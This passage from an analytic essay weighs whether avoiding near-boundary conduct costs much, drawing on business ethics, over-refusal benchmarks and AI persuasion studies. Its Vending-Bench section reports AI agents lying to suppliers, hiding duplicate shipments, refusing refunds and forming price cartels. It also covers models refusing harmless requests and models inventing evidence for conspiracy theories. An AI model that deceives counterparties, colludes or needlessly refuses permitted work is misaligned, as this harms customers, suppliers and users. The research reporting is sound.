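### Overviews that were still unsafe

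Safe completion relies on general answers being safer than detailed ones. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (July 2026) tested this with 20 models and found that general answers often aren't safer. Their benchmark has 115 tasks. An AI model wrote benign, dual-use and malicious versions of each task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. They sorted the answers to the dual-use prompts by the kind of help each gave.

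| Answer to a dual-use request | Share of answers | Share judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General answer to the original question | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of it | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original question | 22% | 52% |

(Outright refusals were very rare.)

General answers were unsafe about as often as direct ones. Someone planning a fraud may not need step-by-step instructions if he can learn from an overview which of a bank's checks is weakest. Answering a safer question instead, such as how customers can recognize the fraud, leaves out that information and can still be useful to most people who ask.

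The models chose how to answer, so the comparison isn't an experiment. They may have given overviews mainly when a question looked dangerous and direct answers when it looked harmless, which would make overviews appear worse than they are. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also an AI model. On dual-use prompts, its harm ratings differed from people's by an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, whereas people differed from one another by 0.56. The gap between 58% and 19% is probably too large for these problems to explain fully, but the gap between 58% and 52% means little.

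In their benchmark, Uppaal and colleagues scored helpfulness from 0 to 1. When a model answered both the benign and the dual-use version of a task safely, the dual-use answer was nearly as helpful, scoring only 0.04 lower on average. This counts against claim C, that giving up near-boundary acts sacrifices much value, at least for tasks that can be done safely. The comparison would rarely include tasks where all the value lies in the dangerous details, because a useful answer to them would have been unsafe.

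Models are still bad at staying within what is permitted. When Uppaal and colleagues gave them all five wordings of a dual-use request, the answers were all safe in 53% of cases, all unsafe in 21%, and mixed in 25%. They also asked the models what kind of response would be appropriate for the prompts that had led to unsafe answers. Some models classed an unrestricted answer as appropriate. GPT-5.4 more often identified that it should withhold something, although it hadn't done so when it answered. A developer who relies on the model to limit its own answers therefore has a reason to keep some safety margin, even if the ideal answer would need none.

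### Harmless requests that look dangerous

The developers themselves see needless refusals as a problem. Claude's constitution, the January 2026 text on how Claude should behave, warns against refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms, assuming bad intent on thin evidence, and adding needless caveats. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, tells models to assume good intentions and be as helpful as the rules allow. Neither document specifies how many refusals of harmless requests would be worth accepting to prevent one harmful answer.

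Researchers measure needless refusals with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* tests nine models on about 10,000 such prompts, made up of 2,000 originals and their paraphrases. Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023, refused 62.2% of them, and a smaller version refused 59.1%. The other seven models refused between 1.9% and 8.2%. None of the models is recent, but the range shows how much needless refusal depends on the model.

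These refusal rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see. The researchers kept only prompts that automatic safety checks found neither clearly harmless nor clearly harmful, so almost no requests for a recipe or a cover letter would have been included. They also added a safety instruction to each prompt and counted refusals by looking for words such as "sorry", which can appear in a helpful answer.

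A rule against one kind of request can also lead a model to refuse safe, unrelated requests. *Safety for Whom?* trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to refuse requests for political manipulation. Its refusal rate on such requests rose from 9% to 85%, but its refusal rate on the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, a standard test of needless refusal, also rose from 2% to 74%. Most of these prompts had nothing to do with politics, but the model had learned to refuse whatever sounded alarming.

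The researchers then also trained the model on pairs of similar political prompts, one harmful and one harmless, to show it where the line was. On 1,539 new pairs, needless refusals fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while correct refusals fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. The model answered about 443 more harmless prompts and 64 more harmful ones, or about seven more harmless prompts for each additional harmful one.

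In real use, harmless requests usually far outnumber harmful ones, which makes the trade-off much more favourable. If one in 100 were harmful, the same change would let through about 2,850 more harmless requests and only about four more harmful ones out of every 10,000 requests. A developer would probably accept that if the four harmful requests were about political persuasion, but might not if they were about making a virus more contagious.

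## Aggressive but lawful business

Many business people believe that a firm has to go right up to the edge of what is permitted to make real money. Albert Carr gave the best-known statement of this view in "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?" (*Harvard Business Review*, 1968). He compared business to poker, where a good player bluffs even a friend and nobody thinks worse of him for it. He argued that business also has the ethics of a game, and that a company that obeys the law may plan its strategy with only profit in mind.

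One of Carr's examples was a firm that sold master keys for cars by mail, even though some of its customers were obviously likely to be thieves. The manufacturer said that no law required him to ask what the keys were for. Carr thought that, until the law changed, the manufacturer was as ethical as any other businessman by the rules of business.

*Albert Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*, a set of course notes, separates Carr's moral claims from his factual ones. The most important factual claim is that success requires such practices and that a firm that avoids them is at a serious disadvantage. This is a version of claim C, that giving up near-boundary acts means losing a lot. Carr supported it mainly with anecdotes.

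The philosopher Joseph Heath accepts more of Carr's view than most critics do. In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), he agrees that business is a contest in which a firm may try to take all of a rival's customers. But he thinks society allows the contest because competition on price and quality gives people better goods for less money, and that tactics that defeat this purpose are wrong even if legal. A shopkeeper needn't reveal the lowest price he would accept, but he shouldn't hide a defect, because he would be profiting from the customer's ignorance rather than from a better product. The key seller also fails Heath's test, since the owners of stolen cars bore part of the cost of his sales.

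In Heath's view, the moral boundary is well inside the legal one, and much of the profit between them comes at somebody else's expense. A firm that gives up this profit loses money, but society as a whole may gain. Carr would answer that if one firm passes up a legal opportunity, another will take it. Sometimes that is true, and the scrupulous firm loses its profit without protecting anybody. Even then, it doesn't follow that the public benefits when any firm makes that profit.

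### Uber and the grey areas of the law

Some companies make changing the law a significant part of their business plan, which Pollman and Barry (2017) call "regulatory entrepreneurship" in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*. Such a company starts in a legal grey area, tries to become "too big to ban", and then asks its users for political support. They give Uber as an example because it pushed against local transport laws around the world and rallied riders and drivers when officials objected.

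In 2016 Uber and its competitor Lyft campaigned against a rule in Austin, Texas, that required fingerprint checks for drivers. They lost a local vote and left the city. A year later the state legislature overrode the rule and both companies returned. *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, by Collier, Dubal and Carter, describes a similar pattern across the United States, in which Uber disregarded existing taxi rules and legislators then wrote separate rules for companies like it.

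Cohen, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*, estimated that in 2015 Uber's basic service gave American riders $6.8 billion of benefit beyond what they paid. They used Uber's own data, and one of them worked there, but the method was sound because they observed how many people still accepted a ride when the price rose. Many cities had capped the number of taxis for decades, so the caps were probably too strict, and exceeding them could raise overall value. The estimate leaves out costs to others, such as traffic congestion and the losses of taxi owners who had paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for a licence.

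*Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) is fairly favourable towards such companies, arguing that their "lawbreaking" can give the public an overlooked chance to react to a law. A city council may not know that its residents dislike the taxi rules until thousands have used an alternative. Pollman and Barry are more cautious and warn of bad results when a company's interests diverge from the public's.

Uber is weak evidence that profit lies at the edge of what is permitted, because in some cities it clearly went beyond what was permitted, and because people remember it for having survived. Aereo, which streamed broadcast television over the internet, gave each subscriber a separate tiny antenna so that its service would fall just within US copyright law. The Supreme Court ruled against it in June 2014, and it filed for bankruptcy five months later. Even Uber, despite its growth, didn't make an annual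 operating profit until 2023.

### Firms that stop at 49 employees

Data on all the firms in a country avoid the bias of studying only the successful ones. In France, many labour laws began to apply when a firm had 50 employees, including requirements to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and to follow a more demanding procedure for large redundancies. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used the resulting cluster of firms with just under 50 employees to estimate the cost of these laws.

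The method, which economists call bunching, compares the number of firms at each size with the number expected without a threshold. Suppose that, without the laws, there would be 100 firms at every size from 45 to 60 employees. With the laws, there are 500 firms with 49 employees and only 20 at each size from 50 to 54. The 400 extra firms at 49 match the 400 missing from 50 to 54, so the extra firms are presumably ones that would have grown a little but stopped at 49.

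We can also estimate the cost of the laws from the firms crowded at 49 employees. A firm that would have had 51 employees gives up only two workers by staying at 49, which is clearly worthwhile. One that would have had 54 gives up five. If almost no firm gives up more than that, the firm that would have had 54 must be nearly indifferent between growing and staying at 49. The extra profit it could have earned with those five workers is therefore about equal to the cost of obeying the laws. At least for firms at the threshold, if they give up more workers to stay below it, the laws must be more expensive.

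Garicano and colleagues, using data from 1995 to 2007, found that the laws cost a firm above the threshold the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. Their main estimate of the loss to the economy was 3.4% of GDP, but this fell to 0.9% if wages could fall freely to offset the cost. About three quarters of the loss therefore depends on rigid wages, which leave some people out of work. An earlier version of the study gave a range from below 1% to above 5%, so the size of the loss is much less certain than the fact that firms cluster just below the threshold.

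Very few firms are in the crowd. In many countries firm sizes roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the share of firms with at least *n* employees is 1/*n*. Then one firm in 50 has 50 or more employees, and the share that would have had between 50 and 54 is

1/50 − 1/55 = 0.0018,

or about one in 550. Weighting by employees instead of firms raises their share to about 1% (if the largest firm has 10,000). The firms above the threshold, most of them far above it, employ more than half of all workers, and they bear most of the cost of complying. So a rule can be expensive without much of the economy being near its boundary.

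The threshold clearly constrains the firms at 49. If a cautious lawyer told one of them to stay at 47 in case an inspector counted differently, it would lose the profit from two more workers. The same advice would cost a bakery with six employees nothing. However, some of the bunching at 49 may exist only on paper, because firms report their own headcounts. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu have argued that under-reporting explains much of the bunching in France. A firm that has 52 employees but reports 49 is over the boundary, and bunching of that kind is evidence of cheating more than of lost growth.

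### When the line is unclear

A headcount is unusually precise for a legal limit. Most of the rules that firms worry about use words like "reasonable", "misleading" or "unfair", and nobody knows exactly where a court will draw the line. Craswell and Calfee (1986) showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* that this uncertainty may lead firms to overstep the limit rather than stay well within it.

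Let *P*(*x*) be the chance that a firm is punished for conduct of aggressiveness *x*, and *D*(*x*) the penalty. If *b* is the extra profit from being slightly more aggressive, the firm keeps going until

*b* = *P*′(*x*)*D*(*x*) + *P*(*x*)*D*′(*x*).

The right-hand side is the increase in the expected penalty. Its first term comes from a higher chance of punishment and its second from a larger penalty. Suppose the penalty equals the harm done. The best level of conduct for society is then where *b* equals *D*′, the extra harm. Because the firm is punished only some of the time, the second term is smaller than *D*′, and with that term alone the firm would go too far. The first term offsets this, and if the chance of punishment rises steeply, the firm may hold back more than is best for society.

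In a made-up example, each step of aggressiveness earns a company 10, and the penalty is always 100. The court's limit is most likely around step 6, but could be a few steps higher or lower. The table compares a country where the authorities catch every offender with one where they catch one in five.

| Aggressiveness | Profit before penalties | Chance of penalty, all caught | Expected profit | Chance of penalty, one in five caught | Expected profit |
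|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 0% | 30 | 0% | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 5% | **35** | 1% | 39 |
| 5 | 50 | 20% | 30 | 4% | 46 |
| 6 | 60 | 50% | 10 | 10% | 50 |
| 7 | 70 | 80% | −10 | 16% | 54 |
| 8 | 80 | 95% | −15 | 19% | **61** |

If the firm knew that the limit was exactly 6 and that the authorities would catch any violation, it would choose 6 and earn 60. When the limit is uncertain and enforcement is strict, it stops at 4. If enforcement is weak instead, it chooses 8, the most aggressive option, although that is almost certainly illegal. Multiplying the penalty by five would make up for the weak enforcement, but the firm would again be too cautious.

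The first firm loses nothing under a company rule against anything above 4, because it has already chosen that margin. The second firm loses 22 under the same rule. Half of that loss comes from giving up conduct beyond the likely limit (61 − 50), and the other half comes from the margin (50 − 39). A manager who blames the compliance department for the full 22 is therefore including 11 that the firm lost by obeying the law.

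Firms cluster just inside a legal limit, as the French firms do, only when the limit is clear and crossing it is risky or expensive. Where the law is vague, the most profitable conduct may be well inside the likely limit or well beyond it. Following Carr's advice to play up to the edge of the law therefore requires knowing where the edge is.

### Tax shelters and tidy factories

Taxes are a good test of aggressive but lawful business, since firms pay skilled people to find what the law allows and the reward is easy to count. Desai and Dharmapala (2009), in *Corporate Tax Avoidance and Firm Value*, found that tax avoidance had, on average, no statistically significant effect on the market value of large US companies, even though saving tax should make a firm worth more to its owners. They estimated avoidance from the gap between the income a company reported to shareholders and the income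 it reported to the tax authority, after removing the part that ordinary accounting adjustments explain.

Their explanation is that a structure complicated enough to hide income from the tax authority can also hide it from shareholders, so managers may keep some of the savings or use the structure to conceal poor results. Consistent with this, avoidance did raise the value of well-governed companies, where large investors watch managers closely. The size of the gain suggests shareholders expected the tax savings to last about five years.

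The average of zero counts against Carr's factual claim, but the result for well-governed companies supports it. The study also can't isolate the schemes closest to the legal limit, because some ways of avoiding tax are uncontroversial. Any gain to the owners was a loss to the treasury, so overall value would rise only if the company spent the money better than the government would have, by enough to cover the scheme designers' fees.

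Ordinary good management is a different way to raise profits. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with large textile firms near Mumbai. Many of their plants had rubbish on the floor, disorganized stores of yarn and no useful records of defects. A consulting firm gave 14 randomly chosen plants five months of free help, and gave six others only the first month, which it spent on diagnosis. The advice covered 38 standard practices, such as maintaining machines on a schedule, recording why cloth was faulty and tracking stock.

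Productivity in the 14 plants rose by 17% in the first year, and the researchers estimated that yearly profit rose by more than $300,000 per plant. These gains didn't require bluffing suppliers or looking for gaps in the law. Asked why they hadn't made the changes before, owners usually said they hadn't heard of the practice or didn't believe it would pay.

The French and Indian figures allow a rough comparison. If wages are two thirds of a firm's costs, avoiding a 2.3% tax on labour saves about 1.5% of its costs. A 17% rise in productivity lets a firm make the same output with about 14.5% less input. Better management is then worth nearly ten times as much as avoiding the labour laws. But the countries and firms are very different, and 20 plants are a small sample. A company that was already well managed would also gain less from better management. Once a firm has made the ordinary improvements,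 the remaining gains are at the limits, which is also why a well-run chemical plant operates at its constraints.

An owner can clean up the plant and still avoid tax, so the gains from cleaning up don't reduce what he loses by giving up tax avoidance. The experiment does show that many firms are far from the point where legal limits are their main obstacle.

### AI agents with a vending machine

An AI agent told to maximize profit is closer to the theorist's relentless optimizer than a mill owner is, and the company Andon Labs has tested many such agents in the same simulated business. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes the first version, in which a language model ran a vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a pointless loop.

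The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. The agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. It finds suppliers on the internet, bargains with them by email, sets prices and stocks the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, some go out of business, and customers ask for refunds. The agent is told that only its final bank balance counts. In a second format, the Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email each other, but each is still scored individually.

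Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the results up to late September. The balances below are averages from runs without competitors, but the descriptions of conduct also cover the Arena.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
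| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed it had made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier it was paying $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused to give. The new supplier matched the false price. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its own notes, and GPT-6 Sol sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

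Earlier models behaved similarly. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 sent competitors to expensive suppliers and organized a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that the model also promised refunds it didn't pay. Opus 5 made no such promises but ignored complaints that deserved a refund. It also went into wholesaling without being asked and offered its rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

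### Hard bargaining and breaking the law

Andon Labs distinguishes asking for a low price, which is normal negotiation, from inventing a price history. Much of the conduct it reports would be illegal, or close to it, if a person did it in a real business. The likely position under US law is as follows.

| Conduct | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Asking again and again for a discount, or threatening to buy elsewhere | Lawful |
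| Selling snacks to a desperate competitor at a high markup | Usually lawful |
| Inventing a competing quote | Possibly fraud, if the supplier relies on it |
| Hiding a duplicate shipment and selling it | A debt to the supplier, possibly theft |
| Promising a refund with no intention of paying | Deceptive, and usually unlawful |
| Agreeing retail prices with competitors | A crime |

The invented quote is the closest case. Carr would probably have called it a bluff, and suppliers may half expect it. But in 1952 the highest court of Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had made up a rival offer to get a higher rent. Courts seldom treat statements about one's own limit as statements of fact, so a negotiator who falsely says "I can't pay more than a dollar" is usually safe, but one who falsely says "my supplier charges me a dollar" has misstated a fact.

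Price-fixing is clearly illegal. In the United States, a manager can go to prison for it for up to ten years, even if the price was reasonable. Opus 5's wholesale offer would probably count as price-fixing too, because the customers it was meant to bind were also its competitors. The cartels also show how far private value can diverge from overall value. When three machines raise the price of water from $2 to $3, the extra dollar on each bottle is only a transfer from the customer, but people who would have paid $2 and not $3 go without, a loss that benefits nobody.

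So the most striking behaviour in these tests provides evidence about the value of forbidden acts, but little about acts near the boundary. A rule that stops an agent from forming cartels just enforces the law. A safety margin would restrict the agent further, for example by forbidding it to mention any competitor's price, even a true one. That could be expensive, because Andon Labs reports that the best models work steadily through the whole year and get good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. Persistent negotiation is well within the law, but an overcautious filter could easily mistake some of it for deception.

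### Whether the misconduct paid

GPT-6 Astra, the most honest model in the September results, also finished with the most money, $1,087 more than GPT-6 Sol, which lied. Computing fees for the simulated year are $810 for Astra and $104 for Sol, and subtracting them would reduce Astra's lead to $381. According to TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two agreements in the July Arena and ended with about $7,400, while Opus 5 broke 11 and ended with about $7,000. If those were agreements to fix prices, breaking them was good for customers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 was the only model to start a price-fixing scheme in an Arena with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it finished behind both.

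Within the Claude family, however, the models that deceived or fixed prices less also earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception of earlier versions and less price-fixing, but also lower earnings. Unlike Opus 5, Opus 5.5 formed no cartels, and it made $1,947 less in the runs without competitors. Giving up cartels can't explain that difference, because an agent with no competitors has nobody to form one with. Opus 5.5's result also falls within the range Andon Labs reports for Opus 5's average, plus or minus $2,094.

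These comparisons show that a model can get the top score without lying, but they can't show how much money honesty costs it, because the models differ in ability as well as in conduct. Astra might have earned even more by lying. A proper test would take one model, forbid it to lie or collude in a randomly chosen half of its runs, and compare the balances with those from the other half.

The simulation also leaves out most of what would make misconduct unprofitable. No competition authority reads the agents' emails, and scoring stops at the end of the year, so later losses from a ruined reputation don't count. In Craswell and Calfee's terms, the chance of punishment is close to zero at every level of aggressiveness, so the most aggressive conduct should look best. It is therefore somewhat surprising that the misconduct had no clearer advantage. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows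 Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that Opus 5 might behave differently in a live business. Petersson replied, according to TechFeed, that nobody has established that models can reliably tell a simulation from reality.

Ordinary competence still seems to matter more than any of the tricks. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times what Astra made. No person has earned this in the simulation, and some of it may depend on very hard bargaining. But the weaker models lost money through mundane mistakes. GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much, once paid a company that had already gone out of business, and bought cans of soda for $2.40. Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 per can before it lied, which was $1.05 less, and the lie saved it another 35 cents.

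## Persuasion by AI systems

Claude Opus 5.5 was trying to persuade a supplier when it lied about what it was paying for soda. AI systems can now do much of the persuasive work of salespeople, campaigners and fundraisers through conversation. If the most effective persuasion is close to lying and manipulation, a system that stays well away from both will be a weak advocate, even for a good cause.

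Frank persuasion means making only true statements, arguing forcefully, and being open about wanting to change the listener's mind. A doctor who presses a patient to stop smoking usually does all three. Frank persuasion can approach two boundaries, deception, which leads the listener to believe something false, and manipulation, which bypasses the listener's judgement instead of informing it, for example with an invented deadline. The law allows much of both, particularly in politics, so these boundaries are mostly moral, or rules that a company sets for its model.

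A forceful speaker can come close to deception without telling a lie. For example, a campaigner might say that crime rose last year but leave out that it had halved over the previous decade. The statement is true but gives a false impression, which researchers call paltering.

If speakers become more persuasive only when they start to lie, the rule against deception limits their persuasiveness. Adding a safety margin to that rule, such as a ban on one-sided arguments, makes them much less persuasive only if true but one-sided arguments persuade much better than balanced ones.

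### More facts, and more false ones

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that persuasion and accuracy conflict. In the study, 76,977 UK adults each chatted with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with the model for nine minutes on average, and then rated the statement again. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

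The most effective of eight instructions to the model was to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that campaigners use, putting the case in terms of the listener's values and drawing out the listener's experiences at length, did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to personal information about the listener, which many people fear as a form of manipulation, added only 0.4 points. These results count against the idea that models become more persuasive as they approach manipulation. However, the strategies came from mainstream research on political persuasion, so they probably didn't include threats or invented deadlines.

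The accuracy results are more worrying. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with professionals', scored 466,769 statements from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues counted a statement as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% did. But when the newest version of GPT-4o followed the instruction to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its statements were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Some of the other changes they tested also raised persuasion and lowered accuracy.

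| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of statements that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier conversations that had persuaded people (Llama models) | +0.3 | +4.9 |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to use invented information | −0.7 | −2.5 |

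(The last two effects on persuasion are small enough to be chance.)

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. They estimated that 29.7% of its statements would be inaccurate, compared with 16.0% for the average one.

This correlation doesn't show that false statements cause the persuasion. A student who writes more in an exam may earn more marks and also make more spelling mistakes, but the extra marks don't come from the mistakes. The most persuasive combination makes 22.1 checkable statements per conversation, compared with 5.6 for the average one. Based on the accuracy rates, about 15.5 of those statements are accurate and 6.6 inaccurate in the most persuasive conversations, compared with 4.7 and 0.9 in the average ones. The number of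 accurate statements more than triples, and that increase alone could explain the gain in persuasion.

About 5.7 of the 16.5 extra statements were inaccurate. That is 34%, twice the usual rate. Accuracy seems to have fallen because a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of accurate ones and starts making mistakes.

Two further results support this explanation. The total number of statements predicted persuasion, but for a given total, having more inaccurate ones didn't help. The model told to invent information was also no more persuasive than it was without that instruction. This test is weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate statements by only 2.5 percentage points. A model that made many more inaccurate statements might have persuaded more people.

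Across the different instructions, each extra statement was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. At that rate, the most persuasive system would lose about 2 of its 15.9 points, or 12%, if it dropped its 6.6 inaccurate statements, and less if it could replace them with true ones. This rough estimate assumes that the statements cause the persuasion, which the data can't establish.

### Models trained to win customers and voters

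Competition could push a model into deception even if nobody asks it to lie. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Each model wrote two versions of every message, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. One method trained the model to imitate the winning versions, and another also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

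The table gives the results of training with the audience's comments. An AI judge counted the messages that misrepresented a product or contained disinformation.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | False messages before | False messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
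| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False messages became more common in five of the six cases, so the worry is reasonable. But El and Zou's summary makes the trade-off look worse than it was. They report a 188.6% increase in disinformation in social media posts, which was a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model. They also pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%.

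False messages were too rare to explain most of the success. After training with comments, Llama misrepresented the product in about three more pitches per 1,000. Even if each of those pitches had gone from an even chance of winning to a certain win, they would account for only 0.16 of the 5.9 percentage points by which the win rate rose. For Qwen's social media posts, the same calculation accounts for at most 1.6 of the 7.5 points.

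Exaggeration that stops short of a clear falsehood may explain more of the gain. The untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. One kind of training added "high-quality materials" to the pitch, and the other added a claim that the case was silicone, which wasn't in the product description. Only the silicone claim is a clear misrepresentation, but the vague boast may sell nearly as well. If boasts like this produced much of the gain, persuasive power does rise near deception, and a count of false messages would miss that rise. Better writing could also have produced the gain, and El and Zou's data can't separate the two explanations.

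Populist rhetoric, such as an attack on the "radical progressive left", is lawful, but some people would call it manipulative. The share of Qwen's campaign statements that used it rose from 26.7% to 29.9%. If all the newly populist statements won, they would account for about half of Qwen's gain in elections.

The link between winning and lying also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education and income instead of a short biography. Training with comments now brought larger average gains in all three tasks. On average across both training methods, populism and misrepresentation in sales increased, but election disinformation didn't. A model can evidently become more persuasive to some audiences without making more false claims.

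El and Zou also tried to train one of OpenAI's models on the election task, but OpenAI's service rejected the job because it blocks training on election material. This is a wide safety margin, since it stops candidates who want help with an honest leaflet as well as those who want to spread lies. El and Zou met no comparable block on sales or social media.

### Facts against conspiracy theories

People who believe conspiracy theories have a reputation for ignoring evidence, so they are a hard test of frank persuasion. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 believers and asked each to describe a theory and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

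On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second, than it did among people who discussed a neutral topic with the AI. In the first experiment, 27.4% of participants went from believing the theory to doubting it, compared with 2.4% of those who discussed a neutral topic. Two months later, the researchers found no measurable return to the old belief.

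The model achieved this almost entirely with true statements. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

Later experiments tested whether the facts were what reduced belief in conspiracies. *Just the facts* varied the conversation in eight ways across 1,297 participants. The effect survived when participants knew that the AI was trying to change their minds, and when it gave them factual information without otherwise trying to persuade them. It disappeared only when the AI had to persuade them without presenting any counterevidence. A further experiment with 955 participants found, as the paper's title puts it, that *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, so the effect doesn't depend on people's attitudes to machines.

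An AI that only offers facts is about as far from manipulation as a persuader can be. In these experiments, the AI lost little by avoiding manipulation, which counts against claim C, that an agent loses much by giving up acts near the boundary. But the AI was also arguing for something true, which made it easy to be honest. The experiments don't show how much a speaker with a weak case would lose by being honest.

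### The cost of an accuracy rule

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured how requiring an AI model to be truthful affects its ability to persuade. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI model argued either for or against it. The model had permission to lie in the first two experiments, but in the third it was told to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

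| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | False statements | Change in belief when arguing against it | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 | 4.0% |

Models that could lie promoted the theories about as well as they refuted them. An automated check rated 91% of the theories as false, so arguing for the true side gave the models no clear advantage on average.

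The accuracy rule then affected the two sides very differently. The model arguing against the theories lost 1.9 of its 12.9 points, or 15%, which is small enough to be chance, though the margin of error is wide and the true loss could be as much as 5 points. The model arguing for the theories lost more than 7 of its 11.9 points, or about three fifths.

Some of the larger loss came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model was supposed to argue for a theory but didn't. It often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented accurate facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect, or about 7.6 points. Weaker arguments therefore explain roughly three fifths of the total loss, and the conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory explain the rest.

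The 7.6 points that remained are the best evidence that persuasion near deception is powerful. The instruction ruled out false statements but not a false conclusion, so the model could still palter by picking out suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Costello and colleagues found that in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate statements, arguing for a theory still raised belief by 10.7 points without safeguards, 11.5 with the standard model, and 5.1 under the accuracy rule.

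A safety margin that also blocked paltering would leave someone promoting a false theory with almost no arguments. It would probably hinder an honest advocate much less, because he can add the missing context and still have a case. These experiments did not measure how much weaker his argument would become.

More lying didn't reliably bring more persuasion, either. The fourth experiment used four newer models, again with permission to invent evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 argued for a theory, 40.7% of its statements were false and belief rose by 23.2 points. Grok 4 raised belief by 20.9 points with 82.1% false statements, and Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1 points with 88.6%. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories. It argued against them in 62.5% of the conversations, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Claude persuaded people at least as well as Grok with about half the share of false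 statements, but the models differ in ability and in how often they followed the instruction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lying.

### Debating champions, canvassers and a limit on length

If honest argument could persuade people only a little, the best human persuaders should have found more effective methods. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers.

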